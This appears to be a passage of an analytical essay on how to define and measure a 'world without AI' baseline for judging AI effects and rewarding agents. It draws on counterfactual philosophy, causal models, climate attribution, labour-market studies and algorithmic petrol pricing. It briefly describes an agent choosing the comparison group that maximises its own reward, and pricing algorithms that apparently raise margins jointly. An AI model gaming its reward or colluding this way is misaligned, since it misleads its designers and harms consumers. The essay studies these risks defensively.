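Long before AI, philosophers struggled to say which facts should stay the same in a hypothetical world. In 1947 Nelson Goodman considered the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts. To judge whether the sentence is true, we keep the facts that oxygen was present and the match was dry, but we can't also keep the fact that the match stayed unlit. Goodman saw no way to say which facts to keep without already relying on other counterfactuals.

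On David Lewis's answer, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but not C. Kit Fine objected that it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, but a world where he presses it and a wire fails looks far more like ours than a world where the war happens.

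Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that everyday resemblance is the wrong measure. He ranked the considerations instead:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that matches our world exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give rough resemblance little or no weight.

The closest world in which Nixon presses the button therefore matches ours exactly until shortly before he presses it. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, which Lewis calls a tiny miracle. Everything afterward follows the ordinary laws, and the missiles launch. Stopping them would require a second miracle, and even then the world would only roughly resemble ours.

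Switching AI off today fits this recipe best, because it concerns a particular moment. But no tiny miracle could turn off every data centre on Earth at once, and a miracle large enough to do so would break the first rule. A small change would have to lead to a shutdown by lawful steps, which could happen in many ways. Governments might order it after a disaster. A solar storm might destroy the equipment along with most other computers, which would leave the junior programmer in a very different position. Lewis accepted that the brief transition into a supposed event could happen in several ways. The route taken would greatly affect what follows a worldwide shutdown, though it hardly affects what follows the striking of a match.

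Lewis also wanted to exclude reasoning backwards from the supposition. In his example, Jim is too proud to ask Jack for help the day after a quarrel. One could argue that if Jim did ask, there would have been no quarrel, so Jack would help. Normally people reject this argument and keep the quarrel fixed. The same argument about AI is that if nobody were using it today, there must have been a catastrophe, so nobody would be hiring programmers either. This version is harder to dismiss, because a shutdown with no earlier cause is the kind of miracle Lewis's first rule forbids.

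"AI was never invented" is harder still. Lewis considered a simpler analysis that attaches the supposed present to the actual past, but noted that it can't handle suppositions tied to no particular time, such as "If kangaroos had no tails". His similarity analysis does cover them, but someone still has to decide where history diverges. If a tiny miracle stops one researcher, another probably makes the same discovery a few years later. Preventing AI's invention would take either miracles in one laboratory after another or an early change that removes the conditions for it. Cheap computing is one such condition, but removing it would also leave few junior programmers.

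Lewis's fourth rule gives little or no weight to rough resemblance, which is a problem for defining the baseline as "a world just like ours, minus AI". The rule has apparent exceptions. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss and the coin comes up heads. It seems right to say that if you had bet on heads you would have won, which holds the result of the toss fixed. Lewis admitted that he didn't know why resemblance seems to matter in some cases and not in others. Anyone describing a world without AI has to make a similar choice about whether to hold interest rates and election results since 2023 fixed, and that choice affects what junior programmers would earn in that world.

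Lewis thought that context normally settles such choices. For example, one could say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Either claim can be right in a suitable conversation, but not both in the same one. An agent that computes prices has no conversation to supply the context, so its designer has to write it down.

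### Pearl: cutting the arrows

The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts instead from a causal model of the kind behind influence diagrams, with an equation for each variable. The modeller sets one variable to a chosen value, deletes the arrows that lead into it and recomputes every variable that depends on it.

*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. A falling needle is good evidence of rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring rain, because the needle's position then no longer depends on air pressure. The paper uses do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x, as distinct from observing that X = x.

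This removes the problem of transitions, because the modeller sets Aₜ to zero without explaining how it became zero. The three readings become three interventions on one model.

Using a model to define a world without AI still requires choices about what else would change. When AI is set to zero, the model's other equations must still hold, and equations about people may not. Suppose an economist uses data from 2026 to estimate how the supply of beginners affects pay, when firms have already adapted their hiring to AI. If the economist sets AI to zero and keeps the equation, the result describes firms that have lost their AI but still hire as though they had it.

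The antecedent "AI was never invented" is also a problem for the intervention account. Most versions of the account handle only simple suppositions that set particular variables to particular values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This antecedent does not specify whether researchers failed, investors lost interest or governments banned the work, and each of these means setting different variables. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can interpret the account's equations without already assuming counterfactuals. If nobody can, the account is circular in the way Goodman described.

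### When removal leaves more than one world

Feedback is a further difficulty, even if everyone agrees on the antecedent and the equations. The influence diagrams used to define incentives contain no loops, so their equations have exactly one solution for given outside influences. But a labour market contains loops, since pay affects how many people train, which in turn affects pay.

The $60 wage in the switched-off world assumed that firms short of programmers would start hiring beginners again. They might not. Suppose a firm's yearly gain from hiring a beginner, in thousands of dollars, is

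G = 50h − 20 − 40a,

where h is the share of other firms that hire beginners and a is the amount of AI, from 0 to 1. Hiring by others helps because rivals who train their own beginners have less reason to poach, and because colleges and senior staff keep up the habit of teaching. AI reduces the gain because it is another way to get the work done. A firm hires whenever G is positive.

Without AI, a = 0. If all the other firms hire, G = 30, so each firm keeps hiring. If none of them do, G = −20, so no firm starts. Both are equilibria, meaning no firm gains by changing only its own decision. The tipping point between them is h = 0.4.

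Now suppose every firm is hiring at first, and AI then spreads. Once a passes 0.75, G is negative even if all the other firms hire, so hiring collapses. Removing AI afterwards doesn't bring hiring back.

| Reading | Value of a now | Equilibria the equation allows | Where this history leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI never invented | 0 | All hire, or none | All hire |
| AI held at an early level | 0.5 | All hire, or none | All hire |
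| AI switched off today | 0 | All hire, or none | None hire |

The worlds in the first and last rows have the same amount of AI but opposite results. An agent deciding whether to hire a beginner expects to gain 30 in one and lose 20 in the other. Both outcomes assume that nothing else disturbs the market. A public scheme that got half of all firms hiring would restore full hiring after AI was switched off, and a severe recession could have ended hiring in a world that never had AI.

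Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, work out the general theory of causal models with loops. One of their examples has the equations

x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e² and x₂ = x₁,

where e is an outside influence. Substituting one into the other gives x₂² = e². If e = 3, both variables equal 3 or both equal −3, and nothing in the model favours either answer. Without the −x₂² term, the equations have no solution at all unless e = 0.

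An intervention can also spoil a model that had a single solution. With the outside influences at zero, another of their examples becomes

x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₁ + x₃, and x₃ = −x₁.

The only solution is that all three variables are zero. If someone forces x₃ to equal 1, there is no solution, because the first equation requires x₁ and x₂ to be equal while the second requires them to differ by 1. Originally x₃ offset every change in x₁, and the intervention stops it from doing so. An AI system that steadies a market could have a similar role. If removing it left the model without a solution, a world without the system would still exist, but the market might never settle on a price that an agent could use.

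Randomness and chaos further widen the range of possible baselines. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test for side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. Agents create and remove patterns, and the test uses the inaction baseline. In a chaotic but deterministic grid, the baseline state is unique only if someone knows the starting state exactly. With any uncertainty, it could take many widely different forms.

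Wainwright and Eckersley therefore use a distribution of states as the baseline. They let the idle grid run, sample 1,000 states, and record how often each square holds each type of cell. They do the same after the agent has acted and compare the two sets of frequencies. This works well enough, although sampling noise still makes two idle runs of a grid with random elements differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The noise shrinks as the sample grows.

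The method depends on the idle grid being roughly *ergodic*, which means that one long run visits the same range of states as many separate runs would. The hiring market isn't ergodic, so a simulation of the switched-off world could run for 1,000 years with no firm ever hiring a beginner and never reach the other equilibrium. Averaging the two equilibria doesn't help either, because an average of h = 0.5 describes a market above its tipping point, which would move at once towards full hiring.

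### What climate science has

Climate scientists routinely get usable numbers for a world without a particular human influence. They run a climate model many times with greenhouse gas emissions and many times without, and compare how often an extreme event occurs. If the event has probability p₁ with emissions and p₀ without, the chance that emissions were necessary for an event that did occur is 1 − p₀/p₁. This formula assumes that emissions are set outside the model and never prevent the event.

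Hannart and colleagues apply it to the European heatwave of 2003. They take such a summer to occur once in 125 years with emissions and once in 1,250 years without, which gives 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9. They chose both figures from wide ranges, and the second could be anything from 350 to 2,500 years. So the climate without emissions is also a distribution with considerable uncertainty, but it is still informative.

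Climate scientists also choose between antecedents, and they state which one they mean. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) uses the fixed-date reading, comparing the heatwave of June 2026 with the climates of two earlier years. A similar June heatwave would have been about 3.5°C cooler by day in 1976 and about 2°C cooler in 2003. For the United Kingdom, Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* (2026) also uses a world without human-caused warming, and finds that such intense night-time heat would have been essentially impossible in that world.

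This is feasible because air obeys the same physical laws with or without the extra carbon dioxide, and because the question is narrow. These studies remove the gas or the warming, but don't try to reconstruct a Europe where nobody had ever burned coal. That would be the counterpart of a world where AI was never invented, and no climate model could simulate it.

Mengel, Treu and colleagues (2021) show in *ATTRICI v1.1* how useful a narrow definition can be. They remove the long-term trend associated with global temperature from daily weather records in a way that keeps unusually warm days unusually warm. Other researchers can then use the altered records in models of crops or rivers while keeping the actual history of land use and farming. Such a world could hardly have existed, because farmers in a different climate would have made different decisions, but it is well defined because Mengel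 and colleagues specify what changes and what stays the same.

The effects of climate change are harder to attribute once they reach people. Undorf, Dimitrova and colleagues point out in *Approaches, challenges, and applications of climate change impact attribution* that climate is then only one changing factor among many, and that others, such as human behaviour and the quality of medical care, can matter at least as much. Climate may also affect how exposed and vulnerable people are, but researchers have so far tended to study only its effect on the hazard.

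Even defining a world without AI is difficult, because no known laws of the labour market stay fixed when hiring habits change. The labour market also shapes AI, since expensive programmers are one reason companies build coding assistants. An economist could follow Mengel and colleagues by keeping today's firms and programmers and subtracting only what the assistants produce. That would give a definite figure, but today's firms and programmers are partly the result of AI, so the figure would include some of the influence it was supposed to leave out.

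### Vague is not undefined

People nevertheless often reason well with vague counterfactuals. Historians ask what would have happened if the Americas had never been colonised. Courts ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act, and in a civil case a probability above one half is enough. Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would clearly have been unhurt if nobody had fired, and a court can conclude this without knowing how the victim would have spent the afternoon.

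Lewis likewise held that a vague term can be well understood. Demanding certainty would rule out far too much. Alan Hájek argues that even "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false, because quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air would end up outside. Many philosophers have tried to resist this conclusion, but whoever is right, a standard that strict would be useless for choosing a baseline.

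So the idea of a world without AI is not meaningless. But courts have an easier job than the designer of a baseline. They usually imagine the world without one act and answer a yes-or-no question after the event, with two sides arguing over the unspecified details. An agent needs a number in advance, and whoever settles those details may benefit from a particular answer. The firm in the earlier example would gain most from the version in which a junior earns $28.

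### A test for each quantity

Whether the comparison is well defined depends on what one wants to compare. A reader can check any quantity in four steps:

1. Write down which AI is missing, from what date, when to take the reading, and what stays as it actually was.
2. Ask whether the quantity exists in that world.
3. List the ways of completing the story that there is no good reason to exclude, including different routes to the removal, different equilibria and different chance events. Estimate the quantity in each.
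4. Compare the spread of answers with the decision that depends on them.

The comparison is *determinate* if the answers are close enough that they all lead to the same decision. It is *determinate within a range* if the answers differ but still rule out some options. It is *empty* if the quantity doesn't exist in that world, or the answers differ too much to rule out any options.

Loops don't always prevent a definite answer. Bongers and colleagues show that a modeller can treat part of a system as a black box if that part has exactly one output for every input, whatever loops it contains. If AI is outside that part and doesn't affect its inputs, removing AI leaves its output unchanged.

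Here is the test applied to the junior programmer, again with illustrative figures:

| Quantity | Reading | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a given program passes a fixed set of tests | Any | Determinate | Nobody's behaviour affects it |
| Junior programmers' pay today | AI held at its 2023 level | Range of $24 to $32 | Hiring starts from its known 2023 state, but firms could have adopted the old models quickly or slowly |
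| Junior programmers' pay in a year | AI switched off today | Empty | Answers run from no jobs at all to $60 |
| Price of checking an assistant's suggestions | AI never invented | Empty | The task doesn't exist |
| This programmer's pay | AI never invented | Empty | The person doesn't exist |

Extra assumptions can make some undefined comparisons usable. If the designer assumes that firms resume hiring after AI is switched off, junior pay has a value again, but that value depends on the assumption as much as on the absence of AI.

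A range can be enough to guide an agent. If the baseline wage is between $24 and $32, an offer of $20 is too low and an offer of $35 is not, whichever baseline in that range is used. Whether an offer of $28 is too low depends on the baseline chosen, so someone has to decide on other grounds, such as a legal entitlement.

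## Can anyone still measure what the world would be like without AI?

Even after a designer has specified which AI is missing and since when, researchers have to estimate what wages, working times or habits of speech would be in that world. Nobody can observe that world, so they need a stand-in. Most compare people, firms or occupations that use AI with others that don't. Some take a trend from before AI spread and extend it to the present.

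Comparing AI users with non-users works only if some of the people, firms or tasks being studied really go without AI, and if those with AI don't affect those without it. If every translator uses AI, there is nobody left to compare them with. If only half do, but their cheaper work drives down what clients will pay, the other half no longer earn what they would have earned in a world without AI.

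Write Y(1, s) for the average pay of translators who use AI when a share s of all translators use it, and Y(0, s) for the pay of those who don't. The baseline without any AI is Y(0, 0). The full effect of AI on a user then splits into two parts:

Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)].

Suppose translators would earn $50 an hour in a world without AI. In today's world, they earn $40 if they use it and $35 if they don't. A study comparing today's users with non-users would find that AI raises pay by $5 an hour, even though users earn $10 less than they would in a world without AI. The study would miss the *spillover*, the effect of other people's AI use on someone who uses none, which here is −$15 an hour. To measure the spillover, researchers need places or periods with very little AI.

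### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran one of the most careful comparisons of this kind. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, so the two sets of tasks were alike on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

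In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR was more concerned about which developers and tasks were missing from the study, and it judged the data unreliable. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

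Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours and the other four to two hours, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 62, or by 38%. If the developer submits only the six, the experiment compares 60 hours with 54 and finds a 10% reduction. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing ones are probably those where AI helps most. It therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the speedup.

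METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Its interviews suggest that people refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but the lower pay probably contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. There were smaller problems too. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

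METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data is only very weak evidence of how much. It lists six other approaches, and each gives something up:

| Approach | What it would fix | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly better paid | Fewer people and tasks drop out | Little information about long-term use |
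| Fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble their real work |
| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | Developers have less reason to withhold single tasks | More developers refuse, and the results are less precise |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | People who use AI a lot differ from people who don't |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, with no need for untreated work | People judge what would have happened badly |
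| Tests of AI agents working alone | No human comparison needed | Nothing about how people would work without AI |

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

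A large speedup from AI may add little value, because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher without AI would spend ten hours on an analysis. With AI, the analysis takes eight hours, and the researcher spends another hour building a dashboard that would have taken 15 hours by hand. AI has made the researcher 1.25 times as fast at the work they would have done anyway, but almost 2.8 times as fast at the work they now do. The larger figure includes the dashboard, which may be worth very little. An estimate of how long the current work would have taken without AI is therefore a poor guide to a world without AI, where the researcher would not have started the dashboard.

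The survey also gives some idea of what it would cost to have a developer work without AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this figure weak evidence, but it expects experiments to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

Better pay could therefore bring back some of the missing developers, but it wouldn't remove the spillover. A developer who gives up AI for one task still works on code that AI may have helped to write, alongside colleagues who use it, so the experiment estimates the effect of one person losing AI for one task while everyone else keeps it.

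### Young workers and their comparison groups

Because AI isn't assigned to occupations at random, labour economists rate each occupation's *exposure*, meaning how many of its tasks an AI system could do or help with, and use the less exposed occupations as the comparison group.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

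That 19% shortfall depends on an assumption about how much the exposed jobs would have grown without AI. If they would not have grown at all, the shortfall is 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a second comparison group, 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, whose employment also grew by about 10%. But AI may have made experienced workers more valuable, in which case it has affected this group too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they don't estimate a causal effect.

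The size of the gap also depends on what they adjust for and whose data they use:

| Comparison for the youngest workers, most exposed fifth against least exposed | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Payroll data to June 2026, no adjustment | −18 |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Adjusted for remote work | −15 |
| Adjusted for the share of graduates | −9 |
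| Payroll data, 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| National survey data, 2022 to 2024 | −2 (interval −5.5 to +1.1) |

The adjustment for graduates halves the gap, and it isn't clear whether to make it. If graduates have had a hard time for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjustment removes a distortion. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

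The pandemic distorts the trend as well. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed up to mid-2020 and then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain. The decline continued for more than three years after that, so a simple return to normal is a less likely explanation.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called AI a flawed explanation for an earlier version of these results. They suggested interest rates as an alternative, because rates began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

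Results from other countries seem to conflict. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. It also reported that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), divided occupations into three groups by exposure and by how well AI complements the work. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment of 15- to 29-year-olds grew by roughly 5%, with no significant difference between the groups.

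Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the American gap came from less hiring rather than from more people losing or leaving jobs, and the French results show the same pattern. The Bank of Canada likewise found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become slower to find work relative to those in occupations with low exposure, while both groups still left or lost jobs at about the same rate. Hiring can fall well before headcount does. A firm-wide headcount also mixes young workers with everyone else, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses either.

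Findings on hiring are mixed. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

The choice of comparison groups also affects the results. Mehdi and Frenette split occupations at the median, so their high-exposure groups include many jobs that are only moderately exposed. A rough calculation from the American figures, giving each fifth of occupations equal weight, suggests that a median split would shrink the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds from 18 points to about 15, and that the gap for 26- to 30-year-olds would be only about 6. Combining age groups, as the Canadian study does, would therefore shrink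 the American gap more than the median split would. The American payroll and survey figures also differ by 11 points over the same years, although both compare the most exposed occupations with the least exposed. The comparison group explains some of the disagreement, but the age range, the outcome measured and the data source explain at least as much.

Firms that have not adopted AI can also serve as the comparison group. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, in a study summarised by the website AI World. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI. Junior hiring slowed sharply at those firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

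Firms and workers that don't use AI are also becoming scarcer. By early 2026, two in three French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, mostly in support functions, according to Genre and Parpais. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports, from Statistics Canada data, that 35.9% of workers in Canada had used generative AI at work in the year before March 2026. Even in hotels and restaurants, 16.3% had. Mehdi and Frenette add that jobs with low exposure to AI, such as cashier, may face other kinds of automation.

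*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, concludes that empirical studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still use AI only modestly. METR had the opposite problem, because its developers used AI so much that they wouldn't stop. A technology's effect may be measurable only for a short period, when it is large enough to detect and enough people still do without the technology.

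Spillovers could bias all these comparisons in either direction. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and both would have grown to 105 without AI. AI removes ten of the exposed jobs, and five of the people who would have held them find less exposed work instead, so the totals are now 95 and 110. A study comparing the two would find employment 14% lower in the exposed group, although AI cut it by less than 10%. If AI instead makes office workers poorer and they eat out less, restaurants also hire fewer young people, and the study would underestimate AI's effect. Price comparisons have a similar problem, since a shop that sets prices by hand still has to respond to a rival's software-set prices.

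### Counting words

Some researchers extend an earlier trend so that they don't need to find non-users. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared this forecast with the actual count. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted. They then calculated how many more abstracts than predicted contained at least one word from a list of such overused words. From this excess, they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and around 40% in some groups of papers. These are minimum figures because an abstract processed with AI may contain none of the listed words.

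In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, revised 2025), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found an abrupt rise after ChatGPT's release in words that it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have read from scripts written with AI's help, but that is less likely to explain the rise in unscripted conversation. If people have picked up these words from AI, researchers can see this spillover, but speech recorded after 2022 no longer shows how people would talk without AI, even when the speaker has never used it.

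The forecast gets worse every year, even if nothing disturbs the trend. Let p₂₁ and p₂₂ be the share of abstracts that contain a word in 2021 and 2022. A straight line through them predicts, h years after 2022,

p₂₂ + h(p₂₂ − p₂₁) = (1 + h)p₂₂ − h·p₂₁.

If each year's share varies randomly around the true trend with standard deviation σ, and the years are independent, the error in the forecast has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + h)² + h²). Take a word with a share of 1.0% in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, and let σ be 0.05 percentage points:

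| Year | Forecast share | Typical error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 1.3% | 0.18 |
| 2026 | 1.5% | 0.32 |
| 2030 | 1.9% | 0.60 |

Fitting the line to more years reduces the forecast error, but the error still grows the further ahead the line is extended. This hardly matters for a word like "delves", because the change in its use is so large. For a word whose use rose by a fifth, the forecast for 2024 may be good enough, but the one for 2030 is nearly useless.

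The formula also leaves out the larger risk, that the trend would have changed even without AI. A forecast from 2019 would have missed the vocabulary of the pandemic. Writers also react to the measurements. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed it out in early 2024 as a sign of ChatGPT, while "significant", another word ChatGPT favours, kept rising. Somebody who counted only "delve" might wrongly conclude that scientists had stopped using AI.

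AI's influence on opinions is harder to measure than its influence on words, because nothing in an opinion shows that a chatbot influenced it. Old surveys provide a trend to compare against, but elections, wars and prices also change opinions.

### What an agent could work with

Researchers can still estimate some parts of a world without AI, with very different errors:

| Quantity | What the evidence gives | Main source of error |
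| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for one programming task if the developer loses AI | Intervals 24 to 47 points wide | Developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most |
| Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs | Gaps from about 2% to 19% | Choice of data and adjustments, and unknown spillovers |
| Base pay of young Americans | Little difference by exposure | AI may have moved pay in every occupation |
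| Use of a conspicuous word in 2024 | An excess many times larger than the error | Small at first, but it grows each year |

The result on pay could easily mislead an agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by paying them less, although their data leaves out bonuses and shares. The agent that assigns work to a junior programmer might compare wages across occupations, find almost no difference and conclude that AI has not altered its incentives. Wages would look normal because the beginners whom firms didn't hire are missing from the wage data.

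A wide interval around an estimate can leave it unclear whether an AI system should earn a reward or a penalty. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for each hour it saves a developer, compared with the same developer working without AI. With the agent's help, the developer finishes a task in eight hours. METR estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers, which implies that the task would have taken 9.8 hours without AI and that the agent saved 1.8 hours. The interval around that estimate runs from 4.9 hours saved to 0.7 hours wasted.

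An agent that produces its own estimate can also choose the comparison group, and a capable optimiser will tend to choose the one that gives it the most reward. The designer would do better to fix the method before the agent acts, keep the data out of its reach, and let it rely only on conclusions that hold across the whole interval. With the interval from the coding example, that last rule gives the agent no reward. Narrower intervals would require more untreated people, and there will be fewer of them each year unless someone deliberately keeps a group untreated.

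Researchers get the best estimates when they take AI away from one person, or for one task, and change nothing else. That comes close to a *single-removal baseline*, the world without one AI but with all the others. This baseline is much easier to measure than a world without any AI, but using it means treating everything the other systems have done as normal.

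## Should an AI's baseline include the other AIs?

How much a designer loses by treating the other systems' effects as normal depends on how those effects combine. If two advertising systems each bring a shop 5 extra sales a day and together bring 10, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because each adds 5 sales whether or not the other is running. The choice matters when AIs do more together than the sum of what they would do separately, or when one AI alone would do everything that both do.

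The designer can remove from the baseline only this AI (the single-removal baseline), every AI of the kind in question (the all-removal baseline), or every system that runs the same policy as this one, whoever owns it (*copy removal*). An AI's *charge* is the change for which the designer holds it responsible. A charge may be a penalty in training or a gain that the designer leaves out of the reward.

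### Two petrol stations

The best field evidence of AIs that have an effect only in combination comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price) then changed.

No public record shows which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from behaviour. In the January 2021 version of their paper, they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. They found 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the changes occurred in the spring or summer of 2017.

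Stations choose whether to adopt, and better-managed ones may adopt first. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, which should reflect headquarters' decisions rather than local conditions. They then compared postcodes with exactly two stations by whether neither, one or both had adopted.

In two-station markets, margins did not change significantly when one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but they rose when both did. The reported rise was 28% in Assad and colleagues' 2020 version of the study and 38% in the 2021 version. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising the study for a competition-law magazine, gave almost 40% for markets of two or three stations. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a webinar by Ershov, gave 30%. The abstract of the published article gives no percentage,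 but it reports the same pattern and adds that in three-station markets, margins rise only if all three adopt. Between versions, the team changed the grade of petrol and the signs it used to identify adopters, which may explain some of the variation.

The finding of no change with a single adopter is less certain than it sounds. The standard errors in the 2021 version imply a range from a 28% fall to a 9% rise with one adopter, and a rise of about 10% to 66% when both adopt. Both stations ever adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

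Several details suggest that the software weakened competition. Stations with no rival in their postcode saw no significant change in average margins, though one would expect a change if the software simply forecast demand better. Where both stations in a market adopted the software, margins rose by 0.6 cents a litre in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after a year. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which made undercutting unprofitable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, says the results "strongly suggest" collusion, citing the 28% figure. Assad and colleagues are more cautious, noting that they could not see the algorithms and knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm.

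*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) studied Sweden, where the software each station uses is known, and found somewhat lower margins on average at stations with AI. But only a handful of stations used it, so there is little evidence on what happens when AI stations compete with each other.

### Four ways to divide 28

This table uses the 28% figure, with the margin without algorithms set at 100. Each row is one possible world. The last column describes an invented case in which either of two recommenders alone would shift a user's view by the same 28 points as both together.

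| AIs present | Petrol margin | User's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 100 | 128 |
| B only | 100 | 128 |
| Both | 128 | 128 |

With both AIs running, the methods give these charges:

| Method | Petrol: A, B | Sum | Recommenders: A, B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single removal | 28, 28 | 56 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Order of arrival, A first | 0, 28 | 28 | 28, 0 | 28 |
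| Shapley value | 14, 14 | 28 | 14, 14 | 28 |
| All removal | 28 for the pair | 28 | 28 for the pair | 28 |

Removing one system at a time counts the petrol price rise twice, once for each algorithm, because removing either would undo the whole rise. The same method attributes no effect to either recommender, since removing just one would change nothing. Attributing effects by order of arrival gives the right total but treats identical systems differently, because it assigns the whole price rise to the second petrol station's algorithm and no effect to the second recommender.

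The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over the possible orders. Write M(AB) for the outcome with both AIs, M(A) and M(B) for the outcomes with one, and M(∅) for the outcome with neither. A's share is

½[M(A) − M(∅)] + ½[M(AB) − M(B)].

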